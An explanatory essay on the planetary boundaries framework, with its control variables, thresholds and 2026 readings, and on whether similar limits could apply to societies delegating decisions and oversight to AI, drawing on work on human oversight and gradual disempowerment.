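# Planetary boundaries as a model for limiting how much societies delegate to AI

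## What planetary boundaries are and what delegation to AI means

Earth-system scientists use the planetary boundaries framework to set limits on human pressure on the environment. It covers nine processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, the living world and the ozone layer. For each process, the scientists choose something they can measure and set a level that people should not exceed. Since 2025, several authors have proposed similar limits for artificial intelligence. The fullest proposal is Silicon Boundaries, from Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, which proposes thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to societal instability outweighs its benefits.

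Such a limit might cover the pressure created by delegation, which here means people handing tasks, decisions, or the checking of decisions to AI systems. Delegation grows in small steps, most of which make sense to the people taking them. Fuel burning and fertiliser use grow the same way, which is why the comparison is tempting.

### Nine limits for the Earth

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues introduced the framework in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009) to try to work out how far people could disturb the Earth without risking abrupt change on a continental or global scale. They chose the Holocene, the stable period of roughly the last 11,700 years, as the reference state for measuring disturbance. Farming and cities arose in the Holocene, and it is the only state of the Earth that civilisations have known. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues report in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*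 (2023) that the average global temperature varied by only about half a degree Celsius either way between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution.

In the planetary boundaries framework, a control variable is a quantity that scientists measure and set a limit on, such as the concentration of CO2 in the air for climate change. The planetary boundary is the limit itself, set as a precaution at 350 parts per million for CO2. The response variable is what the limit is meant to protect, such as the polar ice sheets, which shrink as CO2 rises. Beyond the boundary is a zone of increasing risk, where the danger grows but nobody can say exactly where serious damage begins, followed by a high-risk zone. If people respected all nine boundaries at once, they would be inside what the framework's founders named the safe operating space.

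A planetary boundary is a number that people choose, set at what they judge to be a safe distance from a threshold, the point at which a small further change in pressure produces a large change in the system. Thresholds exist regardless of human judgment; Rockström and colleagues gave the abrupt retreat of Arctic sea ice as an example. For a process such as land use, which has no known global threshold, people set the boundary at what they judge to be a safe distance from a level they consider dangerous. Crossing a boundary makes large or irreversible change more likely, but the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* notes that the consequences need not be immediate or drastic.

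They may be hard to undo, though. Some systems show hysteresis, which means reversing a change requires lowering the pressure well below the level that caused it. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, so it will not grow back at the temperature that first made it shrink.

The 2009 version had figures for seven of the nine processes. By its estimates, humanity had already crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. In the 2015 revision, *Planetary boundaries*, Steffen, Richardson and colleagues raised the count to four. They also named climate change and the integrity of the biosphere as core boundaries, because either could by itself push the Earth into a new state if people crossed it far enough and for long enough. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues proposed limits for all nine processes for the first time and found that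 six had been crossed. Ocean acidification became the seventh boundary to be crossed in 2025.

Some of that rise reflects better measurement. Chemical pollution had no numerical boundary in 2009, so nobody could count it as exceeded or not. Now called "novel entities", it is one of the most exceeded boundaries.

The latest count is from September 2026. Caesar and Rockström (2026), in *Planetary Health Check 2026*, the yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, again put it at seven of nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reported that all seven are getting worse, and gave the position of each process:

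| Process | The human pressure, in brief | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Loss of species, and heavy use of what plants produce | High risk |
| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen and phosphorus, largely from fertiliser | High risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals and other things absent from nature | High risk |
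| Land system change | Clearing of forests | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Disturbance of water in rivers and soils | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | CO2 that dissolves in seawater | Increasing risk |
| Atmospheric aerosol loading | Fine particles in the air | Safe globally, but over the limit in regions such as South Asia |
| Stratospheric ozone depletion | Gases that thin the ozone layer | Safe, though recovery has slowed |

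The nine processes also affect one another. Rockström and colleagues set each limit assuming that none of the others had been crossed, but the same paper counted three as already crossed. The individual limits are therefore probably less cautious than they look.

### Handing over work, decisions and checks

A hypothetical town office that decides housing benefit claims illustrates delegation to AI. At first the caseworkers let an AI system draft the decision letters, but a caseworker still reads each file, corrects the draft and signs it. The drafts are good, so after about a year the office lets the system decide the simple claims by itself, while the staff keep the difficult ones and the complaints. Some people leave and the office doesn't replace them. When an auditor asks how often the system makes mistakes, there are no longer enough caseworkers to reread thousands of files, so the office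 buys a second AI system to check the first.

Nobody in this story decided that people should stop running housing benefit. Each change saved money or shortened the queue, and the claimants may well be better off. But giving up the checking is more serious than giving up the drafting, because the office would find out through the checks if something else had gone wrong.

It can also be hard to tell how much an office has delegated to AI. Suppose a caseworker signs two hundred AI-written drafts a day. Formally, the caseworker has made two hundred decisions and the office uses AI only for drafting, but in practice the office has delegated the decisions too. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) discusses arrangements like this, where a human is present to tick a box and the designers never built the system to respect that human's judgment.

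Their main subject is what people mean by oversight. In the broad, everyday sense it means people reviewing, correcting or stopping what AI systems do, whether before or after it takes effect. Manheim and Homewood think this is too loose for laws and standards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, relies on human oversight without a clear account of what it requires or evidence that it works. So they divide the idea in two:

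- **Control** acts before or during a system's operation, and its aim is to prevent failures.
- **Oversight**, in their narrower sense, reviews what a system has already done or works at the level of policy and governance. Its aim is to detect failures, put them right, and give managers a reason to avoid the next one.

Manheim and Homewood call the two together supervision, which is close to the everyday sense of oversight. In the benefits office, a rule that the system may not refuse a claim without a caseworker's signature would be control, if the caseworker actually considers the claim. A yearly audit of past refusals and a claimant's right to appeal to a person would both be oversight. Testing the system for weaknesses before launch is slightly harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight, but it prevents harm only if somebody then uses a control to fix what the testers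 found.

The distinction matters for delegation because the two can fail separately. Control by people needs someone who can step in quickly enough, and some systems leave no time for that; the fuel injection in a car engine is one of their examples. Boredom, alert fatigue (people stop reacting to warnings when they get too many) and the slow loss of skill also weaken control. Oversight after the fact has more time, but it works only if reviewers can recognise a mistake and somebody can still repair the damage. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but it is harder to compensate a family that lost its flat over a wrongly refused claim. Both control and oversight depend on people who understand what they are looking at. An office can keep its legal power to audit for years after losing the experienced caseworkers who would notice a bad decision.

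Delegation is also hard to measure because the same arrangement can be described in more than one way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can treat the inspector as part of the line, making it one system with a human in the loop, or they can treat the line as fully automated and the inspector as separate oversight. The inspector does the same job either way, so two firms with identical arrangements could truthfully report quite different amounts of human control.

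### How influence could drain away

Delegating to AI could threaten people's place in society if most firms, newsrooms and ministries make the same series of choices, though a single benefits office doing so would not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements by AI, without any takeover.

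Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why these large systems serve people at all. The systems do so imperfectly, but well enough that most consumers in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee whenever they like. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. A larger reason, they think, and one that is harder to notice, is that the systems can't run without people. Coffee is available because customers have money, and customers mostly have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. States, even dictatorships, need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Culture has a rougher version of the same safeguard, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them.

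AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave workers far fewer tasks to move to. Wages would then stop being households' main source of income, and households would have less influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

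People would let this happen mostly because each replacement makes sense for the organization making it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in every post may fall behind its rivals. The argument holds even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would correct the economy, or that voters would correct the state, because a remedy in one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for the lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Companies that grow rich on AI can also spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. As with the Earth's nine processes, trouble in one system makes trouble in the others more likely.

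In a milder outcome, people could stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but make fewer and fewer decisions, with strong economic growth hiding the change. In a harsher one, they could struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

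This argument rests mainly on the claim that societies look after people because they need them. The claim is difficult to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever observed a society that ran without human labour. Their nearest real case is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue and relies less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can act more independently of the public, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, which fits the argument. But an oil state that relies less on taxes still needs human clerks and police officers, so applying its example to a state that needs almost nobody is an extrapolation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the hypothesis more broadly, criticising both this version and a related one by Kasirzadeh.

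If the hypothesis is even partly right, it poses a problem for the usual way of thinking about severe AI risk, which concentrates on events such as an attack with a new bioweapon or a system seizing control. An event-based risk model defines the harmful events and estimates the probability and severity of each. There was no such event in the benefits office. An analyst could examine every purchase and new procedure, find each one harmless, and still miss their combined effect.

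Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track human influence directly. They list as an open question where the "key thresholds or tipping points" lie beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and they offer no figure. They expect caps on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a cap grows with the value that societies give up by keeping it.

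Earth-system scientists faced a partly similar problem in 2009. The pressures they studied had built up from countless reasonable decisions, and some had no known global threshold, but the scientists still proposed limits. However, they could measure CO2 in the same unit everywhere, and they had a record of the Earth before people disturbed it. Delegation has no agreed unit, and it isn't obvious which past state of society could serve as a baseline, as the Holocene does for the Earth. It is unclear whether anyone can still set a defensible limit on delegation, as scientists have done for CO2.

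## How a planetary boundary is set

Scientists arrived at the CO2 limit of 350 parts per million (ppm) through a procedure that they have repeated, with variations, for the other eight processes. In outline, they:

1. choose a process that helps keep the Earth stable;
2. choose a control variable for it, which has to be measurable and has to respond to what people do;
3. fix the reference state, so that they know what the variable was before people disturbed it;
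4. gather evidence on where the response variable changes as pressure grows;
5. mark the range in which serious change might begin;
6. place the boundary at the safe end of that range;
7. compare each year's reading with the boundary.

Most of this is science, though choosing the process and the variable also takes some judgment. Researchers can estimate how the danger grows with pressure, but they can't measure how much danger people ought to accept, and placing the boundary depends on both.

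### Choosing what to measure, and against what

The list of nine processes can still grow. In *The cryosphere beyond a planetary safe operating space*, Su, Rockström and colleagues (2026) proposed limits for the frozen parts of the Earth: land ice, sea ice, snow cover and permafrost. They considered including these in the climate, freshwater or land boundaries, but decided that none of those covered the role of ice in cooling the planet and keeping large stores of carbon out of the atmosphere. Ice may become a tenth process, though the yearly assessment doesn't count it yet.

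Once scientists have chosen a process, they need to measure it. CO2 is relatively easy. A US government agency has measured it daily at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii since the late 1950s (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, *Planetary Health Check 2025*, 2025). Other variables are harder. Satellites can track forest cover, but they can't directly observe many flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and scientists depend on computer models for water in rivers and soils. The value given for a variable can therefore be partly an estimate.

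The variable should also be something people can act on. Nobody can directly slow the melting of Greenland's ice sheet, but people can burn less coal, so it makes sense to put the limit on CO2 and treat the ice sheet as the response variable.

The choice of reference state can change the result, as happened with ocean acidification. Its control variable is the aragonite saturation of surface water, which indicates how easily corals and shellfish can build with aragonite, a mineral in many shells. Saturation falls as the sea absorbs CO2. Scientists set the boundary at 80% of the preindustrial value. In 2025, Sakschewski and colleagues revised their estimate of that value to 3.57, which raised the boundary to 2.86. The current reading of 2.84 is just below the boundary, which means it has been crossed. The sea was becoming more acidic regardless of the baseline, but the revision probably affected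 the year in which the count of crossed boundaries rose from six to seven.

### Climate change in numbers

The reference value for CO2 is about 280 ppm, the pre-industrial concentration. Thompson (2026) notes in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that the concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987.

The framework's founders used the geological past to estimate the CO2 level at which the polar ice sheets might respond. The Earth was largely free of ice until CO2 fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100. They inferred that a critical threshold lay between 350 and 550 ppm, and set the boundary at 350. Later revisions narrowed the zone of increasing risk to between 350 and 450 ppm, and the high-risk zone now starts at 450.

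More recent evidence also favours a strict limit. Sakschewski and colleagues list parts of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, warm-water coral reefs and some permafrost among the systems that may have thresholds at only 1 to 1.5°C of warming. They write that the world would warm by 2.5 to 3°C if CO2 stayed at 420 ppm. The Potsdam Institute (PIK) reported in *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) that the world could reach up to eight tipping points below 2°C, and that temperatures should return in the long term to about 1°C above the preindustrial level.

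The evidence supports a range rather than 350 specifically, and someone willing to take more risk could accept all of it and choose 400. The Earth Commission, a group of scientists that has built on the framework, published two limits for global warming: 1.5°C to avoid irreversible changes to the Earth, and 1.0°C because vulnerable communities already suffer severe harm below 1.5°C. Climate science informs both limits, but they differ in which harms they count, and who is entitled to make that choice is a political question.

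Once scientists have a reference value and a boundary, they can put any reading on a common scale:

normalised position = (current value − reference value) ÷ (boundary − reference value)

On this scale, the reference state is 0 and the boundary is 1, which for CO2 correspond to 280 ppm and 350 ppm. The 2025 assessment gave CO2 as 423 ppm, so its position was (423 − 280) ÷ (350 − 280), or about 2.0. In 2026 the reading was 426 ppm and the position about 2.1. The 2026 reading agrees with the 425.6 ppm in Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026).

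People have therefore pushed CO2 roughly twice as far from its preindustrial level as the boundary allows. That doesn't make the danger twice as large. The score also depends on where people set the boundary. With a boundary of 400 ppm, the same CO2 level would score 146 ÷ 120, or about 1.2.

The formula also works for quantities that should stay high. *A Living Field Guide* (2026), by Globaïa, which draws the assessment's diagrams, gives the ozone layer a reference value of 292 Dobson units (a measure of its thickness), a boundary of 277 and a current value of 285.7. The position is −6.3 ÷ −15, or 0.42, so people have thinned the layer by a little less than half as much as the boundary permits.

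### When two measures of one process disagree

Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing. This is the change people have made to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth from the Sun and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. It covers more than CO2. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate change* explains that other greenhouse gases, particles in the air and changes in how much sunlight the land reflects also affect the climate.

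The boundary for radiative forcing is 1 watt per square metre, and the high-risk line is 1.5. In 2026 forcing was 3.1, more than twice the high-risk line. CO2 was at 426 ppm, 24 ppm below its high-risk line of 450. Climate change is therefore in the high-risk zone when measured by forcing, but in the zone of increasing risk when measured by CO2.

Sangomla lists climate change as a whole as high risk, which means the assessors go by the worse of the two readings instead of averaging them. This fits the precautionary aim, since an average could hide a severe reading.

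The rule doesn't extend to every regional reading, however. One of the 14 readings in the 2026 assessment covers haze over South Asia. It stands at 0.32 on a scale of how much the particles dim sunlight, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25. The global variable for aerosols is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because uneven haze can shift where rain falls. That difference is 0.06 against a boundary of 0.10, so aerosols count as safe even though South Asia is above its proposed limit.

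The normalised position also has a weakness, because the same score can mean different levels of risk for the two climate variables. The high-risk line is at 2.4 for CO2 and 1.5 for forcing, so a score of 2.1 means increasing risk for CO2 but high risk for forcing. Globaïa therefore also draws a version of the diagram that aligns the high-risk lines as well as the boundaries. Measured that way, CO2 has covered 76% of the distance from its boundary to its high-risk line, while forcing has passed its boundary by more than four times the distance between its own two lines.

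### Limits with a known threshold and limits without one

The evidence for thresholds in the climate system is fairly strong. Scientists can explain why melting might start to sustain itself, because retreating ice exposes darker water or ground, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. They also have evidence from the geological record. They still disagree about the exact temperatures of the thresholds, so they set the boundary below the disputed range.

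No one has found a point at which the whole world's freshwater cycle would change abruptly. The two control variables for freshwater are the shares of the world's land where people have disturbed river flow and soil moisture, with boundaries at 12.9% and 12.4%. A single region can dry out abruptly, and Sakschewski and colleagues say that such regional shifts have informed the limits on land-based processes. But nothing in particular happens when either share reaches 13%. The concern is more that both have reached about 22%, roughly twice their near-preindustrial levels.

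Su and colleagues apply this reasoning most openly in their proposal for ice, which sets each limit at the edge of the quantity's Holocene range. For sea ice, the limit is 19.8 million square kilometres, the 5th percentile in a 700-year simulation of the climate of about 6,000 years ago. The actual figure in 2024 was 16.5 million. They call their limits precautionary and provisional.

Researchers can calculate a limit from the past range of almost anything with a long enough record, whether or not it has a threshold. But this shows only that present conditions are unusual. Researchers still need an argument that unusual conditions are dangerous. For the Earth, the argument is that no civilisation has ever lived outside the Holocene range. Critics have raised this objection to the limits on biosphere integrity, which lack a known global threshold. A limit on delegation to AI would probably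 face the same objection, because nobody has found a threshold for delegation either.

Slow systems are harder to assess because they keep changing long after the original cause. The world has about 27.63 million gigatonnes of land ice, which is still above the proposed minimum of 27.48 million. But ice sheets take centuries to respond to warming, and Su and colleagues estimate that past warming will melt at least another 0.64 million gigatonnes. They therefore count the limit as already crossed.

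### Novel entities, a limit crossed without a total

Novel entities include plastics, pesticides, medicines, industrial chemicals and radioactive waste. Nobody can add up the effects of all the synthetic substances in the environment, because companies release thousands of new ones every year and some do more damage in combination than alone.

Scientists chose a control variable that doesn't require them to know the effects of synthetic chemicals. It is the percentage of these chemicals that people release without adequate safety testing, and the boundary is zero.

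Setting the boundary at zero made it easy to show that it had been crossed. Showing that farmers use too much phosphorus requires an estimate of the tonnage, but a single untested chemical is enough to put the untested share above zero, and there are thousands. Sakschewski and colleagues list the current value as "transgressed" and give no figure.

Sakschewski and colleagues place novel entities in the high-risk zone, although no high-risk line exists for this variable and, as they acknowledge, nobody has quantified the zone of increasing risk. They think existing knowledge is enough to justify the placement. They may well be right, but it is an expert judgment and deserves less confidence than the finding that people have crossed the boundary.

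The variable is also odd because it measures a lack of testing rather than harm. It counts an untested dye that happens to be harmless but leaves out a pesticide that passed its tests and later turned out to poison bees. Sakschewski and colleagues would like to replace it with indicators that track groups of substances, such as plastics, from production through release to their effects on the Earth.

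This one is probably the closest match for delegation among the nine processes, because the total effect of delegation is just as hard to add up. A similar rule might limit how many kinds of decision that organisations hand to AI systems without first testing whether the systems make those decisions well. Regulators could apply it long before anyone understood what delegation does to a whole society. But it would miss the harm that Kulveit and colleagues worry about most, which could come from systems that pass every test and do exactly what their owners want.

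### The readings for 2026

The table sets the 2026 readings, from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), against the boundaries in the 2025 assessment.

| Process | Boundary | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 at 350 ppm; forcing at 1 W/m² | 426 ppm; 3.1 W/m² | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | 10 extinctions per million species-years; human use of 10% of plant growth | 100; 21% | High risk |
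| Biogeochemical flows | 62 million tonnes of nitrogen a year; 6.2 million of phosphorus | 165 million; 18.2 million | High risk |
| Novel entities | 0% of synthetic chemicals released untested | Above zero, no figure | High risk |
| Land system change | 75% of original forest remaining | 64% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | River flow disturbed on 12.9% of land; soil moisture on 12.4% | 22.6%; 22% | Increasing risk |
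| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of 2.86 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Atmospheric aerosol loading | Difference of 0.10 between hemispheres | 0.06 | Safe |
| Stratospheric ozone depletion | 277 Dobson units | 286 | Safe |

The differences between these figures and the previous year's probably come from a change in data or methods, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. The figure for remaining forest rose from 59% in the 2025 assessment to 64% in 2026, and the figure for human use of plant growth fell from 30% to 21%. The world did not regrow that much forest in a year, and Caesar and Rockström found that people had exceeded all seven crossed boundaries by more than ever before. Globaïa warns that each edition rescales its readings using its own definitions, so a reading can change even if conditions on the planet stay the same.

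### How crossing one boundary shrinks the room under another

Climate change and biosphere integrity are the core boundaries partly because many of the other pressures work through them. The climate determines how warm and wet each region is, which affects forests, rivers and seas. Living things help to regulate the climate by storing carbon and recycling water and nutrients. Over the past 150 years, land and sea have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases that people emitted, though Sakschewski and colleagues see signs that this capacity is weakening. Fertiliser affects both core processes by creating dead zones in water and releasing nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

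The Amazon rainforest shows how one limit can move because of another. Its trees return rain to the air, and that water falls again further inland, so clearing one part of the forest dries out the rest. Researchers have proposed that the forest might collapse once people had cleared about 40% of it, or only 20% to 25% if the climate also warmed by 1.5 to 2°C, the range the Paris climate agreement aims to stay within. A government that relied on the first estimate and planned to stop clearing at 30% could therefore stop too late.

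Longer chains are also possible. Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic current that carries heat north. The tropical rain belt might then shift south and leave parts of the Amazon drier. If the forest there died, it would release its carbon and warm the climate further. Sakschewski and colleagues describe this sequence but have only limited confidence in how the individual systems behave and affect one another.

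Pressure on one boundary can sometimes relieve pressure on another. Sulphate particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Cleaner air is the reason aerosols are now well inside their boundary, but it also removes some of that cooling and so adds to radiative forcing.

The yearly comparison leaves most of this out, because the assessors check each variable against a fixed boundary. They use the same 75% boundary for forests whether the world has warmed by one degree or two. Warming can therefore bring a forest closer to collapse while measured forest cover stays the same.

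## Biosphere integrity, a limit set without a known threshold

Novel entities resemble delegation because nobody can add up their effects. Biosphere integrity, the boundary for the living world, resembles it because it covers many different things and varies greatly from place to place. Ecologists also disagree about whether the biosphere as a whole could ever reach a tipping point. Earth-system scientists set a limit anyway, and some ecologists have attacked it. A limit on delegation would probably meet many of the same objections.

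Richardson and colleagues use "integrity" to mean that the living world can keep working and adapting even as it changes. They track it with two control variables. One stands for genetic diversity, which species draw on to adapt. The other stands for function, roughly the work living things do in moving energy, carbon and water around the planet.

### Counting extinctions

The variable for genetic diversity is the number of extinctions per million species-years, where a species-year is one species existing for one year. The boundary is 10, which is equivalent to ten species out of a million dying out in a year, and the high-risk line is 100. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 million plant and animal species. At the boundary, about 80 of them would die out each year. At the high-risk line, about 800 would, or about 1% of all species per century.

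In 2009, the framework's founders set the limit at 10 extinctions per million species per year because this was within about a factor of ten of the natural rate, which they estimated from the fossil record at 0.1 to 1. They called the figure preliminary, but later versions of the framework have kept it. Nothing in the fossil record suggests a threshold at 10.

Extinction also lags behind the damage that causes it, since a tree can stand for decades after its seedlings have stopped surviving. Richardson and colleagues use an estimate that around a million species face extinction. If all of them died out within a hundred years, the average rate would be about 1,250 extinctions per million species-years, far above most estimates of today's rate. Because the limit applies to a yearly rate, losses can also accumulate without crossing it. A constant rate of 9 would always count as safe, even though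 species would be disappearing much faster than evolution normally replaces them.

Nobody knows the current extinction rate precisely, because scientists have never described most species, and those can vanish unrecorded. Richardson and colleagues put the rate at more than 100 and called that conservative. Sakschewski and colleagues gave a range of 100 to 1,000 in 2025, and Globaïa gives about 100 for 2026, which is at the high-risk line. These estimates could all be consistent with each other, and all are at least ten times the boundary, so the finding that people have crossed it is much firmer than any of the numbers.

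### From intact populations to plant growth

In 2009 the extinction rate was the only variable for the living world, and it misses a lot of ecological damage. A forest can lose most of its monkeys and large birds, and with them much of its ability to spread seeds, without any species going extinct.

Steffen and colleagues therefore added a variable for function in 2015, the Biodiversity Intactness Index. It estimates how abundant wild species are in a place compared with preindustrial times, averaged over many kinds of plants and animals. They set the boundary at 90%, but knew so little about how the Earth would respond to a decline that their uncertainty range extended down to 30%. The only current value they could give was 84%, for southern Africa.

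*Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*, a 2020 modelling study, points out that a range that wide is of little use for policy. Other researchers had estimated by then that much of the world's land was already below 90%, yet most ecosystems had not stopped functioning. Either the damage had yet to occur or the limit was too strict, and researchers could not tell which from the index.

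Steffen and colleagues had offered the index only as a temporary stand-in, and Richardson and colleagues dropped it in 2023. Nobody had managed to connect it to the flows of energy and carbon that help keep the Earth in its present state. It also relied on experts' estimates of how wildlife had changed, which didn't exist for many regions, including the oceans.

The replacement is the share of plant growth that people appropriate. Ecologists call it HANPP, for human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the carbon that plants capture in a year, minus what they use themselves, and nearly all other life on land feeds on it. People appropriate it by harvesting plants or by preventing growth. Suppose a forest would grow 10 tonnes of carbon a year, and a farmer replaces it with wheat that grows 7 tonnes and harvests 4 of them. The appropriation is 7 tonnes, because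 3 tonnes no longer grow and 4 are harvested.

HANPP is also a proxy. The published figures cover only land, and they count a tonne of carbon from an ancient meadow the same as a tonne from a plantation. But researchers can calculate it for every year going back centuries, and the mechanism behind it is simple, because plant growth that people take can no longer feed anything else. The 2020 modelling study gives it some support. In its simulations, removing plant growth pushed ecosystems towards collapse, and fragmenting habitat made neighbouring areas less likely to rescue them.

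### Where the 10% comes from

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the growth of land plants took up about 55.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year over the Holocene, varying by at most 1.1 billion tonnes. In 2020 people appropriated 16.8 billion tonnes, or 30% of the Holocene figure.

The percentage depends on the baseline. Extra CO2 in the air acts as a fertiliser, and without farming and forestry the land would now grow about 71.4 billion tonnes a year. The same 16.8 billion tonnes is 23.5% of that. Richardson and colleagues kept the Holocene baseline because the extra growth takes carbon out of the air and slows warming, so they think people should leave it alone. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* (2025) turns the 10% limit into a budget of about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year. With today's potential growth as the baseline, the budget would be about 7.1 billion.

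That is a decent argument for the baseline, but the argument for 10% is thinner. Richardson and colleagues observed that the main indicators of the state of nature had declined badly in recent decades, and inferred that appropriation was already well past any precautionary limit and probably in the high-risk zone. They "provisionally" set the boundary at 10% and the high-risk line at 20%. By this measure, people crossed the boundary in the late 19th century, when land use was expanding fast and already had strong effects on species. This reasoning supports a limit well below 30%, but it would support 8% or 15% about as well as 10%.

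The 2026 reading makes the lines look even less certain. The figure fell from 30% in the 2025 assessment to 21%, probably because of new data or methods, and that drop is almost as large as the width of the zone of increasing risk. Both figures are far over the boundary, but 21% puts function in the high-risk zone by only one point, much less than the apparent measurement error.

### A global figure for local damage

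A global average can also hide where the damage is. If people took 10% of plant growth everywhere, the average would be the same as if they took all of it on a tenth of equally fertile land and none elsewhere, but in the second case the animals on that tenth would have no new plant growth to eat. A national average for delegation would have the same problem. It could be the same for a country where every public office delegates a fifth of its decisions as for one that delegates all its benefit claims and none of its court cases, even though the two countries are in different positions.

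Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, tried to deal with this by mapping the damage. They used a computer model of the world's vegetation to calculate two measures, HANPP and EcoRisk, for each half-degree square of land (about 55 km across at the equator) and each year since 1600. EcoRisk scores how far climate change and land use have shifted an ecosystem's conditions. *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues, 2026) explains that HANPP measures the pressure from people, while EcoRisk is closer to a measure of how ecosystems respond.

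They then set local limits by comparing their two measures with ten independent indicators of ecosystem condition, including the Biodiversity Intactness Index and maps of human footprint and forest condition, to see where damage had already occurred. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer* shows the resulting limits. A square leaves the safe range when people appropriate 5% of its Holocene plant growth, and enters high risk at 23%. The corresponding limits for EcoRisk are 0.35 and 0.55.

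With both measures combined, 60% of the world's land is past its local boundary and 38% is at high risk. These local boundaries have better support than the global 10%, because Stenzel and colleagues fitted them to places where other researchers had found damage. But they leave to later research how much of the land can be past its local boundary before the planet as a whole is in trouble.

Some local limits have an even clearer basis. Farmland needs patches of natural habitat, such as hedgerows, for pollination and pest control. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts the critical minimum at 10% to 25% of each square kilometre, and reports that between 33% and 60% of farmland has less than its boundary requires. An ecologist can explain what goes wrong in a field below that minimum much more easily than what goes wrong with the planet at 10% appropriation.

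### Why local collapses may not add up

Barry Brook and colleagues asked in 2013 whether life on land has planetary tipping points. They accepted that single ecosystems can shift abruptly, but objected to concluding from this that the whole planet can too.

Suppose a thousand lakes each turn suddenly from clear to murky, each at its own level of fertiliser pollution. The share of murky lakes at any level of pollution is the share whose threshold is below that level. If the thresholds are spread widely, that share rises steadily with pollution, and a graph of all thousand lakes shows no jump, even though each lake changed suddenly. The total would jump only if the lakes had nearly the same threshold and nearly the same pollution, or if one murky lake could make the next one murky.

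Brook and colleagues looked for these conditions in four pressures on land ecosystems: climate change, land use, habitat fragmentation and species loss. They found that the pressures vary from place to place, that ecosystems respond to them differently, and that the continents have only weak ecological connections. They therefore expected fairly smooth change at the global scale and doubted that a single worldwide number could describe it.

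This argument is convincing for land use, which acts locally. It is less convincing for CO2, which spreads through the whole atmosphere and raises the pressure everywhere at once, although a tundra and a savannah will still respond differently. The framework's founders have conceded much of the point. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues, 2024) associates the boundaries for the living world with local and regional tipping, and suggests only that such tipping might contribute to a planetary shift.

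A later study questioned whether thresholds are useful even locally. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) pooled 36 meta-analyses, studies that each combine the results of many earlier ones. These covered more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. If thresholds were common, the effects should become disproportionately larger and more variable once environmental pressure passed some level. The team rarely found this pattern, either within individual meta-analyses or across them. Mostly, the effects grew gradually as the pressure increased.

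Hillebrand and colleagues also ran simulations with a known threshold and found that a small amount of random variation was enough to hide it. Their main result therefore can't show that thresholds are rare in nature, because the data would look much the same if they were common. But it does suggest that it will be hard to find a threshold in field data and set a limit just below it. They concluded that researchers probably can't put numbers on a safe operating space.

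Other ecologists think this goes too far. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* (2024) describes threshold responses as common, though hard to predict. Some forests, for example, can absorb a lot of disturbance with little loss of function, but only up to a point. The papers in *Special feature*, a collection on the long-term resilience of ecosystems, use sediments and other records of the past to identify several cases in which ecosystems reorganised under outside pressure. Such changes can take longer than most field studies last. None of this is evidence of a planetary threshold, so it doesn't refute Brook and colleagues' argument.

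### "Implausible science, pernicious policies"

The harshest criticism came from José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm in a short 2018 article, "Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity: Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies." (Montoya and Donohue later worked on the Hillebrand study.) The three argued that the limits were arbitrary, that the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity was too vague to test, and that attempts to repair the idea had left it with no meaningful content.

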